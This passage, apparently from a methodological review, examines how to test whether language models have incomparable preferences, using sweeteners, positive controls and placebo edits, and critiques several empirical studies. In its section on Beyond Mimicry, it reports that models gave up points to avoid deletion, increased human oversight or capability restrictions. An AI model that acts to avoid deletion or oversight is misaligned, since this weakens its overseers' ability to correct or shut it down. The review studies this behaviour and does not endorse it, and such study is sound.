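Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, show how much this can matter. They asked models to rate how good it would feel to win amounts of money from £0.20 to £12, either with each amount in its own prompt or with all of them rated together. They then fitted a curve in which the rating is proportional to the amount raised to a power ρ. If ρ is 1, doubling the money doubles the rating, and if ρ is close to 0, the amount hardly affects the rating.

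For the two models tested in both conditions, GPT-5-nano and Kimi K2.5, ρ was about 0.16 to 0.20 for separate ratings and 0.87 to 0.98 for joint ones. A 10 percent increase, as from 10 scholarships to 11, multiplies the rating by 1.1 to the power ρ, so it would raise a separate rating by less than 2 percent and a joint rating by 9 or 10 percent. If the same were true of scholarships, a model could pass the dominance check easily and still give the sweetener almost no weight against a wetland. Tripling the number would raise a separate rating by 19 to 25 percent, which might be enough to change the choice, so a response to a large sweetener doesn't rule this explanation out.

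Choosing is a different task from rating, however. Marks and Vollberg also had nine models choose between a gamble and a sure sum, and five took the gamble at least 94 percent of the time when it was worth more on average. But both options were amounts of money, so the models could compare them directly. Scholarships and a wetland have no common unit, so choosing between them may be more like rating each one separately.

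### Money as a sweetener

*Cash or Comfort?* (Cedro, Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues, 2025) gives reasons for caution about using money as a sweetener, even though more money is better and the tester can adjust the amount finely. In the study, six models acted as a user's assistant and accepted or refused offers of €0.10 to €1,000 for an inconvenience, such as waiting for an appointment, walking further, waiting for food or receiving a painful shock.

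To find each model's price, they kept the inconvenience the same and tried 100 payments, each about 10 percent larger than the last. They asked five times at each payment and fitted a logistic curve to the answers. The price is the payment at which the curve crosses 50 percent.

| Model | Price of a 60-minute wait for an appointment | The same, with reasoning before the answer | Price of a 60-minute wait for food |
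| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | €0.20 | under €0.10 | €2.15 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | €0.96 | €0.92 | €4.19 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | €1.82 | €1.51 | €5.93 |
| GPT-4o | €5.32 | €3.23 | €23.18 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | €7.95 | €0.55 | under €0.10 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | €11.09 | €10.50 | €52.47 |

With some exceptions, the models switched sharply from refusing to accepting as the payment rose. Near the switching point, a small increase in money changed their answers, so they were sensitive to sweetening there. But the prices were unstable. Llama's price for waiting an hour was €0.96 in English, but in Chinese it refused every offer up to €1,000.

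The fitted curve assumes that a higher payment always makes acceptance more likely, but two results contradict this. In one, most of the models tended to reject or undervalue payments that came with no inconvenience, such as €1,000 for waiting zero minutes, and every model did so in at least one scenario. When Cedro and colleagues asked why, the models often replied that such an offer was suspicious. The offer is strange, since nobody pays people to wait zero minutes, and a higher salary in a job advertisement would look more natural. But a tester who adds an unexplained €5 to one of two options may be making a similarly strange offer, and the €5 isn't a sweetener if the model treats it as a warning sign.

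The other result is that some models suddenly became more likely to refuse at the round sums of €10, €100 or €1,000, most noticeably DeepSeek for the appointment and Llama for the food. A tester who sweetened an offer from €9.50 to €10 could therefore have seen acceptance fall. The prompt's awkward wording may have contributed, since it stated each payment in euros and cents, and €10 would have appeared as "10 euros and 0 cents".

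When the models reasoned before answering, DeepSeek and GPT-4o stopped rejecting free money, and Llama, Mixtral and Claude rejected it much less often. The models also refused round sums less often. All six models are now old, so newer ones may have neither problem, but it is safer to sweeten an option with more of something it already contains than with cash.

### A positive control for the scholarships

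As a positive control, the tester can replace the wetland with 10 identical scholarships in a second town. Suppose two models both passed the dominance check at 0.97 and chose A+ over the wetland with probability 0.55. In the control, both models choose each town about half the time when each has 10 scholarships. When the tester adds one scholarship to the first town, one model chooses this A+ option over the second town with probability 0.93, and the other does so with probability 0.54.

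In the model with 0.93, the extra scholarship clearly can change a choice between options that differ in some other way. The log-odds are 2.59, compared with 3.48 in the dominance check, so the sweetener loses about a quarter of its effect when the towns differ. This makes 2.59 a fairer benchmark for the wetland comparison. Adding the 0.08 from the base pair gives 2.67, or a probability of 0.94, far above the observed 0.55. A general failure to use the number is therefore unlikely to explain the result. The model may have no ranking of scholarships and wetlands, though the other explanations of insensitivity to sweetening remain possible.

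In the model with 0.54 (95 percent confidence interval 0.47 to 0.61, 200 trials), the extra scholarship has little or no effect, even though identical scholarships in two towns are plainly comparable. This model's response to the wetland is therefore not evidence of incomparability either.

The tester can fix the experiment by enlarging the sweetener in the town comparison until the model reliably chooses the sweetened option. If 12 scholarships are too few but 15 win with probability 0.93, she should compare 15 scholarships with the wetland. A result near 0.55 would then be informative. If no number is enough, the model may be choosing by town alone, and she needs another kind of improvement.

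The choice of town could also introduce other considerations, such as fairness to the poorer town, so the tester should use several pairs of towns and apply the improvement to each town in turn. A more serious weakness is that both descriptions specify how many scholarships are offered. A model could reach 0.93 by comparing 11 with 10, as it can in the dominance check, and still be unable to use the number when comparing scholarships with a wetland. A stricter control would compare 11 scholarships of £10,000 each with a £100,000 scholarship fund. The options remain comparable, but the model can no longer compare one number of scholarships directly with another. Success would be better evidence that the model values the extra scholarship, though failure could just mean that it didn't do the arithmetic.

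### Edits that leave the value unchanged

A placebo edit changes the text without changing what is on offer. For example, the tester can write €1000 instead of €1,000, or describe a 3-year scholarship as a 36-month one. The second edit is especially useful because it makes the numeral twelve times as large. If this edit makes the model choose the scholarships more often, the model is responding to the numeral rather than the scholarship's length.

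Cedro and colleagues found a case where changing a single space turned Gemini 2.0 Flash's answer from acceptance to refusal at a temperature of zero. A tester should therefore try several placebo edits, which leave the value unchanged, and measure how far they move the choice probability. If they shift p(A over B) by as much as 4 points, the 3-point rise after the eleventh scholarship could be due to the change in wording rather than the added value. For the same reason, the margin in an equivalence test should not be smaller than the typical placebo shift.

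Placebo edits should use ordinary formats. *The Effect of Scripts and Formats on LLM Numeracy* (2026) notes that commas between groups of three digits are common in training text, while apostrophes and groups of two are much rarer. A model that reacted to an apostrophe might just be reacting to an unfamiliar format.

The sweetened and original numerals should also have the same number of tokens. Changing 10 to 11 meets this condition under all three rules in the earlier table, but changing 999 to 1000 does not. Since Cacioli found a gap between 99 and 100 even where the token count stayed the same, the numerals should have the same number of digits too.

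Writing the amounts as words avoids digit tokens. If a model is as insensitive to a change from "ten" to "eleven" as it is to a change from 10 to 11, the way the tokenizer splits digits is probably not the cause. Words don't remove every problem with numbers, because Levy and Geva report evidence that their digit probes also worked on numbers written as words.

A tester can avoid numbers by improving an option's quality instead of its quantity. For instance, each scholarship might cover living costs as well as fees, and several such improvements could form a quality ladder. But the model may treat a new feature as a different kind of benefit, so a quality improvement needs its own dominance check and positive control. If neither an extra scholarship nor a better one changes the model's answers when the alternative is a wetland, but both do when the alternative is another town, a problem with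 numbers is a much less likely explanation.

### Reasoning on and off

A model that must answer with one letter can't write out its reasoning first. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) tested eight leading models on nine numerical tasks and found that they relied heavily on long chains of reasoning to calculate. Running every comparison with and without reasoning shows whether this reliance affects how a model responds to the sweetener.

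Suppose A+ beats the wetland with probability 0.55 without reasoning and 0.93 with it. The model may have needed the reasoning to use the number, or it may have formed a ranking while it reasoned, for example by deciding to compare the options by how many people benefit. If the positive control also rises from 0.54 to 0.93, the model probably had trouble using the number without reasoning. If the positive control was already at 0.93 without reasoning, the model could already use the number, and the reasoning more likely changed how it compared scholarships with wetlands.

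Reasoning doesn't reliably remove the effects of wording. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026) found that neither reasoning nor greater size consistently made models' choices less sensitive to context. Gemma 27B was about three times as sensitive as the smaller Gemma 4B. A tester should therefore repeat the placebo edits with reasoning on.

### From results to diagnoses

The table assumes that p(A over B) is 0.52, that the tester has enough trials, and that she has checked each order of the options separately. The model answers without reasoning unless a cell mentions it.

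| A+ over A | A+ over 10 scholarships in another town | A+ over the wetland | Effect of placebo edits | Most likely diagnosis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.55 | Small | The model doesn't treat the extra scholarship as an improvement. |
| 0.97 | 0.54 | 0.55 | Small | The model notices the extra scholarship only when the descriptions are nearly identical, so the result is no evidence of incomparability. |
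| 0.97 | 0.54, or 0.93 with reasoning | 0.55, or 0.93 with reasoning | Small | The model needs reasoning to make use of the number. |
| 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.55, or 0.93 with reasoning | Small | Reasoning changes how the model compares scholarships with wetlands. |
| 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.55 with or without reasoning | Small | The model can use the number but doesn't do so against the wetland. Incomparability, varying weights, a harder comparison or a wider threshold could explain this. |
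| 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.93 | Small | The model is sensitive to the sweetener. |
| 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.75 | As large as the rise from 0.52 | The model may be responding to the form of the numeral, so the rise is no evidence that it prefers A+. |
| 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.30 | Small | The sweetener counts against A when the wetland is the alternative. |

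## What tests on language models have found

A full sweetening test has near-tied base pairs, a small improvement and a positive control. Each of the four language model studies in this section includes some of these parts, but none includes all three. Ajayi and colleagues come closest, because they improved one option in steps and compared it at every step with the same alternative.

### Seven steps against a fixed alternative

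The experiment uses short descriptions of outcomes from *Utility Engineering*. Ajayi and colleagues kept outcomes with a quality that can improve by degrees and dropped those that differ only in amount, such as receiving $10 or $50, so trouble with numerals is less likely to affect the results than in a test with money. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 wrote three worse and three better versions of each outcome, which together with the original made a ladder of seven steps. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then checked 146 ladders, and 100 passed.

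Ajayi and colleagues show one of the ladders, about happiness, in their slides. On the lowest step, a human feels a faint flicker of contentment for ten minutes. On the fourth step, the original outcome, a human is happy for ten minutes. On the seventh, the happiness is stronger than any the person has felt before and makes them laugh, cry or smile.

The experiment covered 16 configurations, counting the same model with reasoning on and with reasoning off as two. As a dominance check, the models first compared the steps within each ladder, and they chose the better step 97.3 percent of the time. They then compared every step with 30 fixed statements from outside the ladder, such as one about an alligator being saved from death. Each pair had 20 trials at temperature zero, 10 in each order.

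Each pairing of a ladder with a fixed statement gives a curve of seven win rates, and a curve passes if it never falls from one step to the next. On average, only 59.5 percent of curves passed. The share ranged from 10.1 percent for GLM-4.5 Base, which has had no training as an assistant, to 80.1 percent for Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning. When GLM-4.5 Hybrid compared happiness with the alligator, its win rate for happiness fell twice as the happiness became more intense, between the third and fourth steps and between the sixth and seventh.

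A statistical test still found a rising trend in 77.2 percent of the curves, and a formula that predicted held-out choices from the step did better than chance for 95.1 percent of ladders. Ajayi and colleagues conclude that models respond to the improvements but that their values are significantly incoherent. A model that prefers A to B and A+ to A, but B to A+, has a preference cycle.

### What a fall shows

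The 97.3 percent figure counts single answers, while the 59.5 percent figure counts whole curves, each with six chances to fall, so the contrast between them makes the problem look bigger than it is. If falls were independent and equally likely at every step, a rate of about 8 percent per step would leave 59.5 percent of curves without one. The direct comparisons also look worse when counted by whole ladders, since models answered all 42 questions about a ladder correctly in only 817 of 1,500 cases (54 percent). A sweetening test would exclude the steps that a model failed to order before examining their comparisons with B.

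A fall in the win rate also creates a cycle only if the rate drops from above one half to below it. A drop from 1.00 to 0.50 would violate transitivity without creating a cycle, since a model that prefers A+ to A and A to B should also prefer A+ to B. A drop from 0.95 to 0.90 would do neither, because the model reliably chooses the ladder option at both steps. The criterion doesn't distinguish between these three kinds of fall. Ajayi and colleagues define a stricter count, which includes only falls between neighbouring steps whose confidence intervals don't overlap, but they give no results for it.

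Incomparability doesn't predict that an option will be chosen less often after it is improved, either. An agent that doesn't rank happiness against alligators may ignore a small improvement to the happiness, but the improvement gives it no reason to choose the alligator *more* often. And if the agent does prefer A to B, it should also prefer an improved A to B, even if it has gaps elsewhere in its preferences, because incomplete preferences should still be transitive.

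Wording is a plausible cause of many of the falls. The fourth step of every ladder is the original outcome, and Opus wrote the others. In the happiness ladder, the third step describes mild happiness in 22 words, while the fourth step is only seven words long. The seventh step adds involuntary laughter and tears. GLM's two falls against the alligator happened at these two changes. To test whether style matters, a tester could rewrite the original outcome in the longer style without changing how happy the person is, as in the placebo edits described earlier.

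GPT-5.5 also checked whether each step changed only the intended quality. Of the 146 ladders, 9 clearly passed, 22 failed, and the result for the other 115 was inconclusive. Ajayi and colleagues kept inconclusive ladders that passed the other checks, so at least 91 of the final 100 may contain a step that changes something besides the intended quality.

### A criterion that flat curves can pass

A model that has no ranking between the ladder and the fixed statement might almost never pass the test, or always pass it, depending on how it picks an answer.

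| How the model answers | Win rates | Chance that the curve never falls |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flips a fresh coin on every trial | Scattered around 0.50 | 0.18% |
| Picks an option arbitrarily at each step, then repeats that choice in all 20 trials | 0 or 1 at each step | 6.25% |
| Always picks the first option | 0.50 at every step | 100% |

In the first row, the win rates come from seven independent counts out of 20, and the chance that they never decrease is about 1 in 560. The second row has 128 possible sequences of seven zeros and ones, and only eight never decrease, because all the zeros have to come before the ones.

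The first row shows the insensitivity to sweetening that a tester is looking for, but it would almost always fail the criterion as incoherent. The third row shows only order bias, yet it passes as perfectly coherent. A model with a complete ranking can also fail if its answers are noisy. Ajayi and colleagues give an example of a coherent curve that rises from 0.10 to 0.90 in steps of 0.10 or 0.15. If those were a model's true choice probabilities and its 20 trials were independent, its measured curve would fall at some point more than half the time.

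At a temperature of zero, however, the 20 trials of a model that answers without reasoning amount to little more than two answers, one for each order. Random noise is therefore unlikely to explain most of the falls in that condition, which supports the claim of incoherence. But each fall depends on how the model reacted to a single wording of each step, so the falls could still reflect arbitrary choices like those in the second row.

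The test for a rising trend has a related weakness, because it counts 20 identical answers as 20 separate observations. If a model chose the alligator at the first six steps and happiness at the seventh, in both orders, the test would show a highly significant trend, although the model changed its answer only once.

The pass rate may reveal little about the size of the falls. Only 10.1 percent of GLM-4.5 Base's curves passed, yet 87.4 percent had a significant rising trend. The trend test counts only upward trends, so many small dips in rising curves are a better explanation for the low pass rate than a strong trend in the wrong direction, which is the explanation given in an appendix. Ajayi and colleagues scored this model from its token probabilities instead of its written answers. If they used those probabilities directly as win rates, a dip of one hundredth would be enough to fail a curve.

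### The flat curves of Opus 4.6

Claude Opus 4.6 has the highest pass rate, but its average curve is almost flat. Ajayi and colleagues infer that unclear ladders can't explain its failures, because the model orders the steps correctly in over 98 percent of direct comparisons. That may be right about the curves that fall, but flat curves count as passes, so an inference about failures doesn't cover them.

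With reasoning on, 80.1 percent of Opus's curves never fall, and 58.0 percent have a significant rising trend. So at least 22.1 percent of its curves never fall but have no significant rise, and these must be flat or nearly flat. The corresponding minimum for GLM-4.5 Hybrid without reasoning is 0.4 percent. Part of Opus's lead may therefore come from not responding to the improvements.

The most likely reason is a ceiling effect, or a floor effect at the other end. If a model would always save a life rather than give someone ten minutes of happiness, it will never choose any step of the happiness ladder, and the curve stays at zero. The predictive test fits this explanation. When Ajayi and colleagues shuffled the step labels, their formula could predict choices only from the identity of the fixed statement. Guessing would score 50 percent, but the formula was still about 76 percent accurate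 for Opus, the highest of any model, compared with 53 percent for Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super without reasoning. For Opus, then, the fixed statement often seems to determine the choice regardless of how good the ladder option is.

Opus has a clear preference on those pairs, so they provide no evidence about incomparability. But an average curve could also be flat because some individual curves rise while others fall, or because the model picks the same letter in both orders, which keeps the curve at 0.50. To distinguish these cases, a tester would have to count how many individual curves are flat at 0, at 0.50 and at 1.

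Ajayi and colleagues also argue that because most win rates are near 0 or 1, the models' choices are firm but inconsistent with one another. But at a temperature of zero, even a slight preference looks firm. Repeating the comparisons at a temperature of 1, or reading the token probabilities, would show whether falls occur mainly where the model is close to undecided. If they do, the model may have no settled ranking of those options. Falls between firm choices would be much stronger evidence of incoherence.

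### Reasoning and kinds of value

Six models took the test both with and without reasoning.

| Model | Curves that never fall, without reasoning | With reasoning | Curves with a rising trend, without reasoning | With reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% | 63.5% | 58.0% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% | 79.1% | 75.8% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% | 89.6% | 74.3% |
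| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% | 82.3% | 70.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% | 77.2% | 66.3% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% | 86.1% | 76.8% |

Reasoning raised the pass rate of every model except GLM-4.5 Hybrid. The gains were largest in the GPT-5.4 family, where Nano with reasoning did better than the full-sized GPT-5.4 without it. Ajayi and colleagues take this as a sign that reasoning matters more than size. Larger models in this family didn't always do better, since Mini beat the full-sized model both with and without reasoning.

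The last two columns complicate this account, because reasoning made a rising trend less common in all six models. Some of the curves that stopped falling may therefore have become flat, perhaps because the model reached a rule such as "a life matters more than a mood" and applied it at every step. That would make the model more consistent but less sensitive to sweetening. The amount of reasoning may also have differed between models, because the GPT models could write at most 150 or 200 tokens, while the others could write up to 3,000.

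The pass rate also depends on the subject. Without reasoning, it averaged 38 percent for personal freedom, 40 percent for religion and 68 percent for life and species. With reasoning, the averages were 39, 43 and 89 percent. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that models do worse where their training text contains real moral disagreement. They argue that general imprecision would have affected all subjects equally.

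Such a pattern would fit a theory of incomparability, since people also find questions of religion and freedom hard to rank. But the categories are small, with one ladder for religion, three for personal freedom and four for life and species. Each ladder yields only 30 curves per model, so GPT-5.4's rise from 7 to 10 percent on religion with reasoning reflects just one more curve passing. The effects of general imprecision could also vary by category. Where one option is far ahead, as when a life is at stake, small errors don't change the choice and the curve passes. Opus with reasoning scored 100 percent on life and species, which could mean that it followed every improvement or that none of them mattered.

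A tester could turn the experiment into a sweetening test by keeping only the pairs where the original outcome and the fixed statement nearly tie, then repeating those comparisons at a higher temperature and improving the fixed statement as well. As a positive control, she could compare the happiness ladder with a different pleasant experience of the same length, which should lose once the happiness is intense enough.

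### Points against penalties

Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025), in *Beyond Mimicry*, reversed sweetening by making one option gradually worse. A model chooses 1, 2 or 3 and receives that many points, and the prompt tells it to maximise points. In five versions of the prompt, choosing 3 also brings a penalty for the model, such as less computing power, more human oversight or deletion, at a level from 0 (none) to 10. A sixth version instead offers free time for choosing 2. The researchers collected 50 answers at each level from eight models, which gave 48 combinations of model and version.

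In 23 of the 48 combinations, the level had a statistically significant effect on how often the model chose the 3 points. But Mikaelson and colleagues found what they call meaningful preference coherence in only five. In one of these, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro gradually gave up the points as restrictions on its capabilities increased. The other four were sharp switches, three of them in response to deletion. Claude Opus 4.1 took the 3 points at deletion level 0 and refused them at every higher level, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 took them at levels up to 4 and refused them from 5 onwards.

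The remaining 43 cases are weaker evidence of incoherence than this suggests. Mikaelson and colleagues found no trade-off in 26 of them. In four of the six categories, for instance, Opus 4.1's choices didn't change at all with the level. A model that obeys the instruction to maximise points would behave this way, and it would have a complete ranking in which more points always come first.

The other 17 combinations count as weak, although some of the changes were large. GPT-4o's rate of choosing the points varied between 0 and 100 percent as the deletion level rose. A combination reaches a higher tier only if the rate never moves the wrong way between the 11 levels, so a few stray answers out of 50 could put a strong response in the weak group. The ladders have much the same problem.

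The fitted curves also include something close to a sweetening result. Mikaelson and colleagues estimate a switching point, the level at which a model should choose 3 half the time, and a slope, the change in log-odds per level. At the switching point, making the penalty one level milder slightly improves a nearly tied option.

| Model and penalty | Slope | Predicted probability of choosing 3 when the penalty is one level milder |
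| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, capability restriction | −2.77 | 0.94 |
| GPT-4o, capability restriction | −0.73 | 0.67 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, oversight | −0.43 | 0.61 |

On this estimate, Sonnet 4.5 responds strongly to a slightly milder restriction on its capabilities but only weakly to slightly milder oversight. The weak response could mean that the model has no clear ranking of points and oversight. It could also mean that a one-level change in oversight matters little to the model, or that the model doesn't distinguish the levels. The experiment has no dominance check, which could help separate these explanations by asking the model to choose between two levels of oversight with the points held equal. The logistic curve may also fit badly where the answers were erratic.

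Nobody carried out the penalties, so the models were making choices in a story about themselves and may not have treated the penalties as real, either. Mikaelson and colleagues considered whether a model might avoid deletion only to score more points later, so they told the models that this was the final round. They report paradoxical results that don't fit a purely strategic explanation.

### Portfolio choices and a misleading completeness score

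*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* scores twelve models on the completeness axiom, and most come out above 0.95. However, the score measures only how much probability a model gives to the labels on offer. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.758 because about a quarter of its probability went to other tokens. Some models tend to begin an answer with a formatting symbol such as an asterisk, which would lower the score whatever their preferences.

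Other results in the study are more useful for sweetening tests. In one condition, models chose between two portfolios with the same expected return and risk. The portfolios were exactly equal by construction, so each label should receive half of the probability. GPT-4o put under 1 percent of the probability on the less likely label, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 put almost none on it. Llama 3.1 8B came closest to an even split, at roughly 58 to 42.

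These results support Mazeika and colleagues' suggestion that a model may express indifference by always giving the same letter, though it might do the same with options it can't rank. The identical portfolios would be a good calibration test before a sweetening experiment. If a model always gives the same letter when the options are identical, a tester knows how it responds to an exact tie and can check whether a small improvement to one option breaks the tie.

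The same study found that all twelve models preferred a portfolio with a higher return and less risk. When one portfolio was gradually changed from worse than a fixed alternative to better, every model switched its choice at some point. The models could still be insensitive to small improvements, because the first test only required them to give the better portfolio more than half of the probability, and the second didn't measure how large a change it took to make them switch.

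A better measure is the estimated utility function, which rises with expected return and falls with risk. For the seven open-weight models, a single function of this kind explained 89 to 98 percent of the variation in the log-odds, after a correction for order. This is fairly good evidence that these models have something close to a complete ranking of simple portfolios. Tests with small sweeteners still call for caution, because models differ greatly in how strongly a difference in utility affects their choices.

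Suppose a model is equally likely to choose either of two portfolios, and a tester raises the expected return of one from 10 to 11 percent. According to the estimates in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, the probability of choosing the improved portfolio would rise to about 0.80 for Google's Gemma 4 31B but only to 0.51 for Llama 3.1 8B. Llama would look insensitive to the sweetener even though one utility function describes its choices well. It would also pass the study's dominance measure, since 0.51 is more than one half. A dominance check that required a choice probability of 0.95 would show that the sweetener was too small.

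The portfolios are easy to compare because they differ on the same two numbers. The experiment therefore resembles a positive control without a hard comparison. A model might respond smoothly to an extra point of return when choosing between portfolios, but not respond to the same improvement when the alternative is a donation to a museum.

### Someone else's incomparable options

*Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* uses preferences that the researchers know to be incomplete. They gave four models a person's ranking of single items and asked which of two bundles the person would prefer. Suppose someone ranks four books in the order a, b, c, d. This ranking doesn't settle whether she prefers a and d together or b and c together, because the first bundle has both her favourite book and the one she likes least.

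All four models almost always imposed a ranking by choosing the bundle with the best single item, even when that bundle contained only that item and the other contained 20. Most of their answers didn't state this assumption. When the models wrote and ran code, they built the same assumption into the program, and every answer on these undetermined comparisons was wrong.

This rule can hide incomparability from a sweetening test. When a tester asks which bundle the person prefers, the model picks the one with book a nearly every time, so the pair never looks close enough to serve as a base pair. Adding a fifth, less desirable book to the other bundle makes no difference, because the model still chooses by the best item. Its answers then follow a complete ranking, even though the person they are supposed to represent has given only an incomplete one.

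Models don't always err in this direction. In another task, the researchers listed a person's choices between pairs of items and asked about a pair not on the list. The choices imply an answer only if they form a chain between the two items, such as a over b and b over c. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro often gave an answer when no chain existed, in some cases by counting how many comparisons each item had won. GPT-5.2 and OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b sometimes stopped searching too early and declared a pair incomparable when a chain did exist.

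Offering "not enough information" as an answer helped Gemini recognise open questions, but it led Claude to choose that answer even when the question had a solution. An "I can't rank these" option would therefore affect models differently. A tester who wants to include one should first try it on lists like these, where she knows which pairs the person has left unranked.

The task concerns another person's preferences, so the results don't show whether the models' own preferences have gaps. The results matter most for a model that chooses on someone's behalf. If a user has never decided how to weigh a shorter commute against a larger flat, an assistant that ranks the two without telling her will recommend a flat as though she had already decided.
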